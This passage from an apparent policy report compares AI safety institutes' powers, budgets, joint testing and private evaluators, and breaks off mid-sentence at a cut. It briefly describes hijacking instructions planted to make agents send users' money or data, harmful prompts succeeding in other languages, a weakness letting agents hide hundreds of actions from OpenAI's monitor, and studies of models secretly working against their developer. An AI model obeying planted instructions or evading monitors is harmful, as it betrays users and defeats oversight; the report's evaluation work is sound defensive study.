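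| Worried employees | MPs consider their protection insufficient | They can use the Office's secure reporting tool |

On paper, a company can hide much less from the Office than from AISI. But even under a legal duty, a company can't disclose information it doesn't have, and Virkkunen said that developers are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. Officials also have to know roughly what to ask. Testers who work directly with the model can find behaviour that nobody at the company recorded.

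### Does goodwill get more than law?

Supporters of the British arrangement can point to Claude Mythos Preview. By May 2026 AISI had tested the model, while the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission's spokesman avoided a question about whether it had requested access. In return for access, AISI could find flaws for Anthropic, and it had no power to fine the company for them.

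This is good evidence that goodwill brought earlier and deeper access, but not that the EU's law failed, because the power to demand access was still three months away. OpenAI offered the Commission access to another model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, in the same month. The approaching powers may have encouraged that offer, so some apparent goodwill may be preparation for the law.

Access based on goodwill also depended on the American government. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI regained access after 17 days, following talks between British ministers, the American government and the companies. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 without giving access to any organisation outside the United States, according to an AISI letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that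 serve us*. A British law would have given companies a reason to resist the American pressure, though the pressure would have remained.

A tester that needs a company's permission may soften its work to keep its access. AISI's published work doesn't look softened. It published its unflattering September findings on GPT-6 Astra and still got a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. But any softening would most likely be in the tests AISI chose not to run or the findings it left out, which outsiders can't see. A regulator that prefers friendly talks faces some of the same temptation, and Mätzler described the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. However, a company can't legally shut the Office out for publishing something unwelcome.

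### Is Britain moving towards a law?

In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek legislation to regulate the developers of the most powerful models. About 20 months later it had published neither a bill nor a consultation (Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*). In August 2026 Narayan said that ministers would consider regulation if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public (IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*).

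The summer's accidents increased the pressure. The government's update to Parliament on 7 September included £115 million for two programmes, one on biosecurity and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents, but no bill on frontier AI. Narayan (2026) argued in *Artificial intelligence update* that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the accidents. This may be true, but one of the accidents happened at AISI, so even the government's experts had not followed those practices closely enough.

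A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Alex Sobel, an MP, introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI to ban superintelligence. Members of the House of Lords proposed powers to shut down data centres or AI systems as a last resort. The government rejected these powers, saying Britain could not "simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

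In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that his plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly protects essential services such as hospitals and power companies. The amendment should help officials find out how AI security incidents happen, and detailed rules are to follow after consultation (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

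In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) thinks the amendment would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In *Cyber security*, Miller sees a much narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He adds that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all, and that the minister could not immediately give MPs an example of what the clause would cover. Both could be right, because the clause may reach many companies but only after something has gone wrong. AISI would still need an invitation to test a model before release.

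The Commons committee on business and science wants to go much further. In November it called for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator that could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training and block a release. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes the plan, under which AISI would supply technical evidence to the regulator but remain separate from it. This separation might preserve some goodwill, since AISI itself would not punish anyone. But companies would know that its evidence could reach the regulator, so they would probably become more guarded unless the law also gave AISI a right of access.

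Burnham did not adopt the plan on 30 November. He promised to pass the cyber bill, according to 10 Downing Street, but announced no bill on frontier AI. Two days later, The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* still described his plans in terms of the G20. Britain therefore seems to be moving towards a legal power to investigate incidents, but not yet towards a statutory footing for AISI or a right to test models.

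### Expertise without authority, or authority without expertise

If alignment is easy, the lack of authority is probably the larger gap. Known methods would work, so the main problem would be developers who neglect to use them, and those developers are the least likely to volunteer for testing. About 30 companies had stayed out of the Office's informal talks. They were in trouble over training data rather than safety, but their number suggests how many firms a voluntary arrangement can miss.

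If alignment is moderately hard, lack of expertise matters more. A regulator that can't tell a good safety argument from a bad one will approve whatever is well written, and its approval may provide false reassurance. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) makes a similar point about the 1830s, when laws to protect children in factories achieved little until Britain created an inspectorate to enforce them, starting with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The example also counts against the approach of Narayan's own government, because inspectors without a law would have achieved even less.

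If alignment is very hard, a government needs experts to recognise the danger and authority to stop development. AISI's directors could warn Burnham that AI capabilities might advance faster than the ability to control them, but neither they nor he could order a developer to pause. The EU has more power because it can keep a model off the European market, but that would not stop an American company from training the model or using it internally.

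One argument for building expertise before legislating is that expertise takes years to build, while a frightened parliament can pass a law in days. Waiting to legislate is a reasonable bet if there is clear warning of the danger, but AISI's directors doubted there would be. Britain has already gone more than two years without the law its government promised.

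## What the institutes of smaller states add

Most governments have neither a testing team as large as AISI's nor the leverage over AI companies that the European Union gets from the size of its market. Several have set up safety institutes anyway. The joint tests these institutes have run on AI models are the best evidence of whether a smaller institute adds anything to what Britain and the United States already do.

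### Seven institutes

The Singapore AI Safety Institute is the most active of the smaller states' institutes. It leads the country's AI testing in partnership with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. The institute is based at the Digital Trust Centre, a national research centre at Nanyang Technological University that runs on a $50 million grant that began in October 2022. The grant covers all the centre's work and started a year before any country had an AI safety institute, so it is a poor guide to the institute's own budget.

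South Korea's institute does not aim to regulate. Its director, Myuhng-Joo Kim, calls it a "sherpa guiding the way toward a safe AI era", according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). Under that agreement, the Korean and Canadian institutes will exchange information on risks and testing methods. Canada's institute has also published an argument that evaluators should be open about how they reach their results, and its research programme helps fund the Alignment Project. Japan's institute has worked mostly on testing models in different languages.

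France has its own institute, INESIA, although the European AI Office also covers France. Australia has drawn on researchers at Data61, part of its national science agency, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years but no documented computing facilities of its own, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

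They also worked out what each institute did in three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025, and how many people each contributed to the last one. These counts include everyone credited as an author, so they are only a rough guide to staffing.

| Institute | People credited, July 2025 | Tests in which it ran models | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 12 | 3 | Led part of every test |
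| Australia | 14 | 2 | Repeated tests and ran hacking challenges |
| Canada | 9 | 0 | Cantonese and Farsi |
| South Korea | 7 | 1 | Varied the models and settings |
| France | 6 | 1 | New tasks and a different scoring method |
| Kenya | 4 | 0 | Kiswahili and new fraud tasks |
| Japan | 3 | 1 | Co-led the test of ten languages |
| Britain, for comparison | 11 | 3 | Led the hacking tests |

India hosted an international AI summit in February 2026 but does not belong to the group that organised these tests. Other countries' institutes had to cover Hindi and Telugu.

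### A network that dropped "safety"

That group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Britain, the United States, the European Union and the seven countries in the table with smaller institutes. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

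MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) drew attention to the word missing from the network's new name. Members gave different reasons for taking part, but the British and American governments could both accept "measurement" as a goal. Narayan, the British minister, spoke of building trust in AI. The American centre wanted to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

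The new name probably changed the work less than it might seem. The two larger joint tests had covered crime, privacy and hacking rather than loss of control, and their organisers cared more about improving methods than scoring particular models. It is more worrying that Adan and colleagues found no published joint test after July 2025. Over the following year, AI models became far better at hacking, while the Network mainly produced guidance.

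Members completed their first full guidance document at their July 2026 meeting in Seoul. It covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, get a model to perform at its best and record what happened, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Good advice on these points could prevent some of the set-up errors that AISI made that year. But a government can't tell from a guidance document whether its staff know how to follow it.

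### Testing agents in nine languages

The July 2025 test was the Network's largest. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, and AISI led the work on hacking.

For fraud and leaks, the institutes assembled 156 tasks in English, mostly from public benchmarks, and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In some tasks, the user asked the AI agent for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user's request was innocent, but the agent encountered a hijacking attack with instructions to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The rest were innocent requests that an agent could easily handle unsafely, such as posting several tweets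 from a file when one of them contained a password. All the tools the agent used were simulated.

Singapore's team gave the tasks to two models, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B). Two other models judged each attempt, and people then checked the results in their own languages. Depending on the language, Model A passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, with an average of 46%, and Model B passed 14% to 35%, with an average of 23%.

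An agent failed if it either did something dangerous or refused an innocent request, so these results are less alarming than they look. In English, agents were unable to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks.

An agent could also pass because it was incompetent. Canada's team found that hidden instructions were less likely to work in Farsi than in English, and suspected that the models weren't good enough at following instructions in Farsi. The models also made more mistakes with their tools in Farsi, so they often started a harmful task without finishing it. The team expected models to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improved. In any language, a weak model's good behaviour in tests may disappear once it becomes more capable.

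Comparing languages was also difficult because there were few tasks and Singapore's team ran each only once. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{156}} \approx 0.08,$$

or about 8 percentage points either way. Model A passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. If we treat these as separate samples, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in twelve, even if the model were equally safe in both languages.

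Translation added errors that a larger sample would not remove. If translators changed a person's name in a task but not in the tool that looked that person up, the agent could fail because of the mismatch. The tasks also came from benchmarks with different kinds of attack, so results for fraud and leaks might differ because the benchmarks differ. Seah and colleagues didn't name the models, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the work.

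The hacking tests had similar problems. AISI, Australia and the European AI Office gave two open-weight models 119 challenges, with ten attempts at each. Later analysis found that 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's showed signs of a fault in the test environment. In one challenge, the instructions named a file that didn't exist. The detailed results in the written account show that Model E did worse when testers made its output more random, but the list of key findings wrongly attributes this to Model F.

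Some of the findings also went out of date quickly. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely helped either model, but by 2026 AISI was allowing far more for the best models. Seah and colleagues recommended that testers find out where extra tokens stop helping before they set a limit, and that advice has lasted better.

### Languages that larger institutes neglect

Smaller institutes have made their clearest contribution in testing models across languages. In February 2025 the Network published results from a test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff translated more than 6,000 prompts. One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. The models did slightly worse in most other languages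 than in English, though on privacy they did worse in English than in some of the others.

The AI judge that scored the answers disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of those in Japanese and 15% of those in Telugu. In the most common kind of disagreement, a model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. A government that relied on the judge would have thought the models safer than they were. Japanese is itself a major language, so a large institute can't avoid this problem just by adding a few major languages to its tests.

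Local knowledge also matters when a task depends on law or custom. Canada's team assessed answers in Cantonese from the point of view of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts meant to test for misuse did not work under Canadian law. Kenya contributed ten new tasks on phishing, impersonation and other fraud to the July test, which therefore included risks that Kenyans had chosen.

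These results matter outside the countries concerned. If a safeguard fails in Swahili, someone in London can exploit the failure using translation software. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested this kind of weakness in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English, but gave unsafe answers 9.3% of the time in five other languages.

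That experiment took about two hours on a personal computer, so a country doesn't need a government institute to find such a weakness. However, the experiment used one AI model to translate the prompts and another to judge the answers, and human reviewers had found automated scoring unreliable in several languages. The institutes' advantage is that they can organise native speakers to check thousands of answers. Universities could too, but they would have less reason to repeat the work for every new model.

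### Checking each other's results

There is some evidence that smaller states' institutes can independently replicate other teams' tests. In the test of ten languages, Japan and Australia repeated parts of Singapore's work in Japanese and Mandarin Chinese on slightly different computer set-ups. In the July test, AISI, Australia and the European AI Office first ran the hacking challenges with the same settings, then each changed different ones. Such replication can show whether a result depends on one team's computers or choices.

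France's team questioned the scoring method. Singapore had asked the AI judges to identify the type of task before deciding whether the agent had behaved safely. The French team pointed out that the testers already knew the type of task, and wrote a simpler prompt that left out that step. South Korea tried models of different sizes and found that larger ones usually passed more often, with one unexplained exception on fraud.

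Most of the joint tests repeated a shared design. The teams largely used the same tasks and pass criteria, so they could all have made the same mistake. A second institute would add a more valuable check by designing its own test of a danger that AISI or CAISI had reported. No joint test is known to have included such a check on an unreleased frontier model.

### Specialist skills and a reserve

There is less evidence that smaller institutes have skills that the larger ones lack. Singapore's institute has experience of testing complete AI products as well as the models inside them. Its partner agency, IMDA, is working with the non-profit FAR.AI to study how chatbots persuade people, especially vulnerable users, according to *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026). FAR.AI announced the project in July 2026 and has a commercial interest in making its new office look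 useful to governments. AISI already tests persuasion, so this would be a speciality only if Singapore produced better or different results.

INESIA recommends that evaluators short of time, computers and experts start by asking what decision their results could change, then run a quick test to see whether a longer one is worthwhile. This is good advice for AISI too, and it addresses the risk that an institute publishes competent reports that no official uses.

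The idea that smaller institutes could be a reserve of expertise has been partly tested. The United States helped to lead the first joint testing exercise in 2024, played a small part in the second, and missed the third. The others went ahead without it, using software that the American centre had published to run the hacking challenges. Joint work can therefore continue after an institute that helped start it withdraws.

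Replacing the American centre's access to unreleased models would be much harder. When AISI lost its access to new models under American pressure in September 2026, a smaller institute would have been a poor substitute because it would have had to ask the same companies. Smaller institutes could carry on AISI's tests if it closed, but they would have little protection against the same pressure on the developers.

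Singapore is the most likely to take on a larger role, since it is the only member besides Britain to have led and run part of every joint test. It may also get better access to models. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore's digital ministry in October 2026 and promised technical exchanges on evaluating its models. Such exchanges would still give Singapore much less access than a right to test models before release.

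### Are they testers or diplomats?

A sceptic could say that small institutes can't do enough testing to matter because they have few staff, limited computing power and little access to the models that worry governments most. On this view, they repeat AISI's work or send people to meetings. The record supports some of this. The teams that led the joint tests also ran the main experiments, while Canada and Kenya are not known to have run a model in any of them. Much of the Network's recent output is guidance, and its members have signed further agreements with one another about sharing guidance.

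Canada's case suggests that a lack of money may not be the only explanation. Canada is a rich country with many AI researchers, and it may have chosen to concentrate on languages and analysis while others ran the models. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the published reports whether Canada or Kenya chose its role.

Computing power is probably the least serious limitation. South Korea tested six open-weight models of various sizes five times each, and France ran its own model for a complete set of tasks. Running an existing test is often affordable, as AISI's hardest cyber range showed, but designing a good one requires experts, who are scarce. More computing power also does not give an institute access to unreleased models.

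Pooling helps most with the shortage of qualified people. The seven smaller institutes supplied 55 of the 70 people credited in the July 2025 test. AISI could have hired translators, but it would have struggled to find so many people who knew both AI testing and the relevant languages. Because the institutes shared the work, each had to review only one to three languages.

Pooling does less for independence. Kenya's team wrote its own fraud tasks, but Singapore's team ran them and supplied the scoring rules. Kiswahili was among the languages in which the AI judges were least reliable, so the people best placed to notice the judges' mistakes had little control over the judging. Adan and colleagues argue that each participant should get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test. This would make joint tests slower to organise, but Kenya could repeat its work without waiting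 for Singapore.

Diplomacy could also be valuable in itself. AI Safety Asia (2026), a non-profit, argues that joint testing builds enough trust for officials in different countries to call each other and compare evidence during a crisis. This is plausible, since AI agents can attack computers in several countries before any government understands what is happening. But the Network has not publicly shown that it can do this in a real emergency, and officials could build the same trust more cheaply through regular exercises between their cyber agencies.

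Burnham's offer in November 2026 to share AISI's expertise would address a shortage. Kendall had already said in April, after AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). But ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports the offer without a budget, a timetable or a list of countries. Britain's October agreement with Canada is a bit more specific. The two governments will share information on frontier models and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

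AISI can teach people and share software, but it can't give another government access that a company has granted only to AISI. If the other institutes all learn the same methods from AISI, they may repeat its mistakes, which would make them less useful as a check on its work. Staff exchanges would help more if visitors came home able to build and run their own tests, and AISI then asked them to look for errors in its results.

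## What the institutes cost and what would justify the cost

Britain has expertise to share because it has spent more than other countries on developing it. Mint's *AI oversight* calls AISI the world's best-funded agency for testing the most advanced AI models. Even so, in 2025–26 AISI cost about half as much as the system that keeps Britain's units of measurement accurate, and the US centre costs far less than AISI. Spending this little could be worthwhile even if an institute makes a disaster only slightly less likely.

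### What Britain and the United States pay

Under the June 2025 Spending Review, which sets British departments' budgets for several years, AISI was due to get £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That October DSIT (2025) split this evenly into £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. This was 9% less than the £66 million AISI had in 2025–26, before accounting for inflation, although DSIT said the money was meant to "maintain current operations".

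After the summer's accidents, the Chancellor, John Healey, promised AISI £120 million on top of the existing plan, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Professional Security's *Budget comments* confirms that the money was in the October Budget. The Treasury's announcement doesn't say how many years the money covers. If AISI gets it in equal parts over the last three years of that plan, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

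FedScoop reported that the US centre received $10 million from Congress in each of the three financial years to September 2026. The centre also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, which brought its 2026 funding to about $15 million. Trump requested $27 million for 2027, but Congress was slow to decide, and in mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a committee draft.

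| Budget | Amount a year | In dollars | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025–26 | £66 million | $89 million | Over 100 technical staff |
| AISI, original plan from 2026–27 | £60 million | $80 million | – |
| AISI, if the extra money covers three years | £100 million | $134 million | – |
| US centre, from Congress | – | $10 million | Less than a third of AISI's |
| US centre, 2026, with the loan | – | $15 million | As above |

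The dollar figures use the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million.

Estimates of how much more Britain spends differ mostly because some include the loan and others don't. Transformer included it and found that AISI had almost six times the US centre's funding. Mint left it out and compared £66 million with $10 million, a ratio of nearly nine. Using the £60 million plan instead of the £66 million figure gives a ratio of eight.

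These ratios all leave out some of the resources the two bodies can use. AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth many times its annual budget. The US centre borrows specialists from other agencies through TRAINS, and those agencies presumably pay their salaries.

### What a bigger American centre would do

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has made the most detailed case for spending more. It listed the tasks that Trump's AI Action Plan and Lutnick's announcement gave the centre, then estimated the staff and computing power each would need. It concluded that a limited version of the centre would cost $26 million a year and a full version $84 million.

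| Function | Cost in the full version | What the full version adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million | Work with the military research agency DARPA, and hackathons |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6 million | More than basic tests and baseline standards |
| Follow AI progress and run tests | $13.7 million | More tests, run more often, and closer work with intelligence agencies |
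| Share findings and work with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | Standards for incident response, and help protecting companies' secrets |
| Support staff, overheads, contractors and computing | About $32 million | – |

IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200. It adds 10% for overheads, then another 18% for contractors and computing. If $P$ is the cost of staff in millions of dollars, the full version implies

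$$1.10 \times 1.18 \times P = 84, \qquad P \approx 65,$$

which would pay for about 185 people. The limited version would have about 57. The assumed salary is close to the highest pay in AISI's adverts, so the same money buys fewer people in Washington than in London.

The most doubtful part of this estimate is the cost of developing tests. IFP expects the tests to last for many years without major changes, so that the engineers who build them can move on to other work. But AI models beat AISI's hardest cyber range sooner than AISI had predicted, which suggests that tests may not last that long. A centre would have to keep building new tests to measure the best models, so this cost probably wouldn't fall much.

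Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million a year, not far from IFP's figure. The $20 million in his bill is less than even the limited version would cost. FedScoop reported that he withdrew his amendment for the larger sum because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need, while Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that capped the bill's funding. Both explanations could be true. Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

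The government could find much of the money without a new law. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that managers can move roughly 70% of it between projects. Raising the centre's funding from $10 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of that flexible money. NIST's other laboratories would lose the same amount, so the centre's supporters would have to show that the money does more good at the centre.

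IFP calls the full version an exceptional return on investment because it would cost about as much as one F-35 fighter jet. This shows that the government could afford it, but estimating the return also requires a figure for the benefits. DSIT says that each pound of public research spending in Britain brings £8 of net benefits in the long run, but that is an average across fields from space to medicine, so it can't be used to work out what an AI safety institute is worth.

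### How much safer would £60 million have to make us?

An institute can justify its cost by making a very expensive disaster slightly less likely. Let $c$ be its yearly cost, $S$ the size of the loss, and $\Delta$ the amount by which the institute reduces the chance of that loss each year. Then it breaks even when

$$\Delta = \frac{c}{S}.$$

The £60 million in this example is AISI's original planned budget. Every other input is an illustration, not an estimate.

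If the loss would be £300 billion, AISI has to make it 0.02 percentage points less likely each year to justify its cost, or one chance in 5,000. If the loss would be £3 trillion, roughly what the British economy produces in a year, 0.002 points is enough, or one chance in 50,000. Because these changes are so small, the case for the institutes can look obvious.

It looks less obvious once the benefit depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose the easy and intermediate worlds each have a probability of 0.4 and the hard world 0.2. Suppose also that AISI reduces the yearly chance of disaster by 0.01 points in the easy world and 0.03 in the intermediate one, but raises it by 0.05 in the hard one, perhaps because clean test results make ministers less cautious. The average reduction is

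$$0.4(0.01) + 0.4(0.03) + 0.2(-0.05) = 0.006$$

percentage points. This passes the test for a £3 trillion loss, where the expected benefit is £180 million a year, three times the budget. It fails for a £300 billion loss, where the benefit is only £18 million.

Small changes to the inputs can reverse the answer. If the probability of the hard world rises from 20% to 26%, with the other two worlds still equally likely, AISI no longer pays for itself even against the £3 trillion loss. Above about 29%, AISI makes disaster more likely on average, so it would be a bad investment even if it cost nothing. People's estimates of the probability that alignment is hard could easily differ by more than this.

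The example leaves out smaller benefits, such as fewer ordinary cyberattacks. If those were worth £42 million a year, AISI would break even against the £300 billion loss too. The example also counts every loss in full, whoever suffers it. If only a tenth of a worldwide loss fell on Britain, and ministers cared only about that tenth, AISI would have to reduce the risk ten times as much to break even. This gives every country a reason to let other countries pay.

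The extra £120 million needs its own calculation, because an institute's first £60 million may do much more good than its next £40 million. The increase comes to £40 million a year over three years, so to break even it would have to make a £3 trillion loss another 0.0013 percentage points less likely each year. Even then, AISI may not be the best use of the money. The same Budget included £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in infrastructure and £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue, and either could do more good per pound.

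### Why nobody knows the real figures

Nobody has measured how much AISI changes the risk of disaster, and a direct measurement may be impossible. A disaster on this scale has never happened, so researchers have no record from which to calculate how likely one would be without AISI. Even if such disasters happened regularly, researchers would need thousands of years of data to detect a change of one chance in 5,000. They also can't compare Britain with an otherwise identical country that has no institute.

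Most of the benefit would come through other people's decisions, which makes it even harder to trace. If AISI finds 20 flaws in a model, outsiders rarely learn how many the developer would have found anyway, because companies don't usually publish what they already knew.

Governments could collect better evidence without measuring the disaster itself. A developer could record the flaws it knows about before AISI starts testing, so that both could later count the new ones. AISI could also ask officials about their plans before showing them its results, then check whether they do something else. These records would show whether $\Delta$ could plausibly be much above zero, though they would not give its value.

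### Could private evaluators do the work instead?

If AISI closed, private organisations would still test AI models. In the illustration, assuming the £3 trillion loss, AISI breaks even only if at least a third of its effect would not have happened without it.

There is good evidence that private evaluators can find serious problems cheaply. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, though the evaluators had not checked the fixes. At IFP's staff costs, two people for three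 weeks cost about $40,000, not counting preparation and OpenAI's time. The work was directly relevant to loss of control.

The public got much less from the evaluation than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details, and the evaluators couldn't reveal what it had removed.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four private evaluators, which the newsletter thezvi describes in detail.

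| Evaluator | What it will examine | Time | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Substantive talks with staff who are not pre-approved must involve OpenAI |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of training by reward | – | Covers one training run at first |
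| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks | Can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | How models work internally, to find and fix problems in training | – | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo and METR will look for behaviour that ordinary tests miss, which is what a government would most want to know about if alignment is hard. The terms have improved since the summer. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI removes evidence for other reasons, Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

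But these agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Thezvi noted that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

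Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI has too much control over who investigates it and what the investigators see. The magazine is not a neutral critic, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of its complaint. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly.

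AISI would not necessarily get better access, since companies can refuse it too, but it chooses its own questions and is accountable to ministers rather than to the company it is testing. It can also get help from the NCSC and warn the prime minister about what it sees across several companies. METR can compare companies as well, but an agreement with one of them may stop it from telling a government what it found there.

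It is also hard to say how good the private evaluators would be without governments. Several use AISI's Inspect software. OpenAI said its four agreements supported its commitments under the voluntary accord AI companies signed at the White House in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. So some of the evaluators' access came from political pressure, which officials can apply more sensibly if they have their own experts.

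A government could pay private evaluators instead of building a large institute. This would probably work well for routine tests and would make the evaluators less dependent on companies and donors. Officials would still need enough expertise to choose the tests and recognise bad work, so a small institute that buys much of its testing looks more sensible than none.

### Where the experts would otherwise work

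An institute's budget leaves out part of its cost, because the people it hires could have done other work. If a researcher leaves METR for AISI, the government gains an expert whom private testing loses. If the same person would otherwise have helped a company build more capable models, the move might also do good by taking them off that work. Several of AISI's founding leaders came from safety and governance teams at AI companies, so at least some of its senior staff probably left work that was already useful.

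Private evaluators are short of people too. Mother Jones reported that two METR researchers and a colleague from another non-profit spent only six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

This is a serious problem for plans to expand the US centre quickly. At IFP's rates, $15 million pays for about 33 people, so the full version would need roughly 150 more. Kratsios told Congress he hopes to attract such experts for "tours of duty". If most of the new staff came from METR, AISI or the companies' own safety teams, the total amount of safety work would grow much less than the centre's budget. Training newcomers would take longer, but it would increase the number of experts.

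## What lasts when political priorities change

Training new experts at a technical body takes years. Most of that investment is wasted if the next government dismisses them, or keeps them but ignores their work.

### Five things to keep or lose

An institute needs staff, access to models, money, freedom to publish and influence on decisions, and it can lose any one of these while keeping the rest.

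| | UK institute | US centre | US national laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff, some on 24-month contracts | A small team with no permanent head | Thousands of scientists with long careers, few of them in AI safety |
| Access to models | Broad, with a 17-day interruption in 2026 | Grew from two companies to five | Good for nuclear tests and for their own research |
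| Money | A planned cut, then £120 million extra | Still $10 million a year from Congress | Billions for science, but no assured sum for AI safety |
| Freedom to publish | Kept | Restricted since June 2026 | Little, because much of the testing is classified |
| Influence on decisions | Strong in November 2026, though it depends on a few people | Apparently slight in the Mythos decision | Clear on nuclear misuse, slight on other AI risks |

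The US centre had its widest access to models just before the White House halted its reports. In July 2026 the White House also launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws across government, and left the centre out, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Judged only by the number of its testing agreements, the centre would have seemed to be growing stronger.

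Its staffing is harder to judge. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) mentions departures but gives no number. The centre was still trying to recruit under its previous name. A CAISI job notice, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, cites a special hiring power for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates".

Some of these losses are much easier to reverse than others. An official can halt publication one day and allow it again the next, but experts who leave take their knowledge with them. Two organizations outside AI show what can happen when a government lets a whole team go.

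### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, when many members felt outmatched by the president's technical experts. OTA studied subjects such as energy, health care and missile defence, and set out options without recommending any. By 1995 it had 190 employees and a budget of about $22 million, according to the American Institute of Physics' *On the Edge* (1995). IFP's full version of the US centre would employ about as many people.

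Congress stopped paying for OTA that year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes the main complaints:

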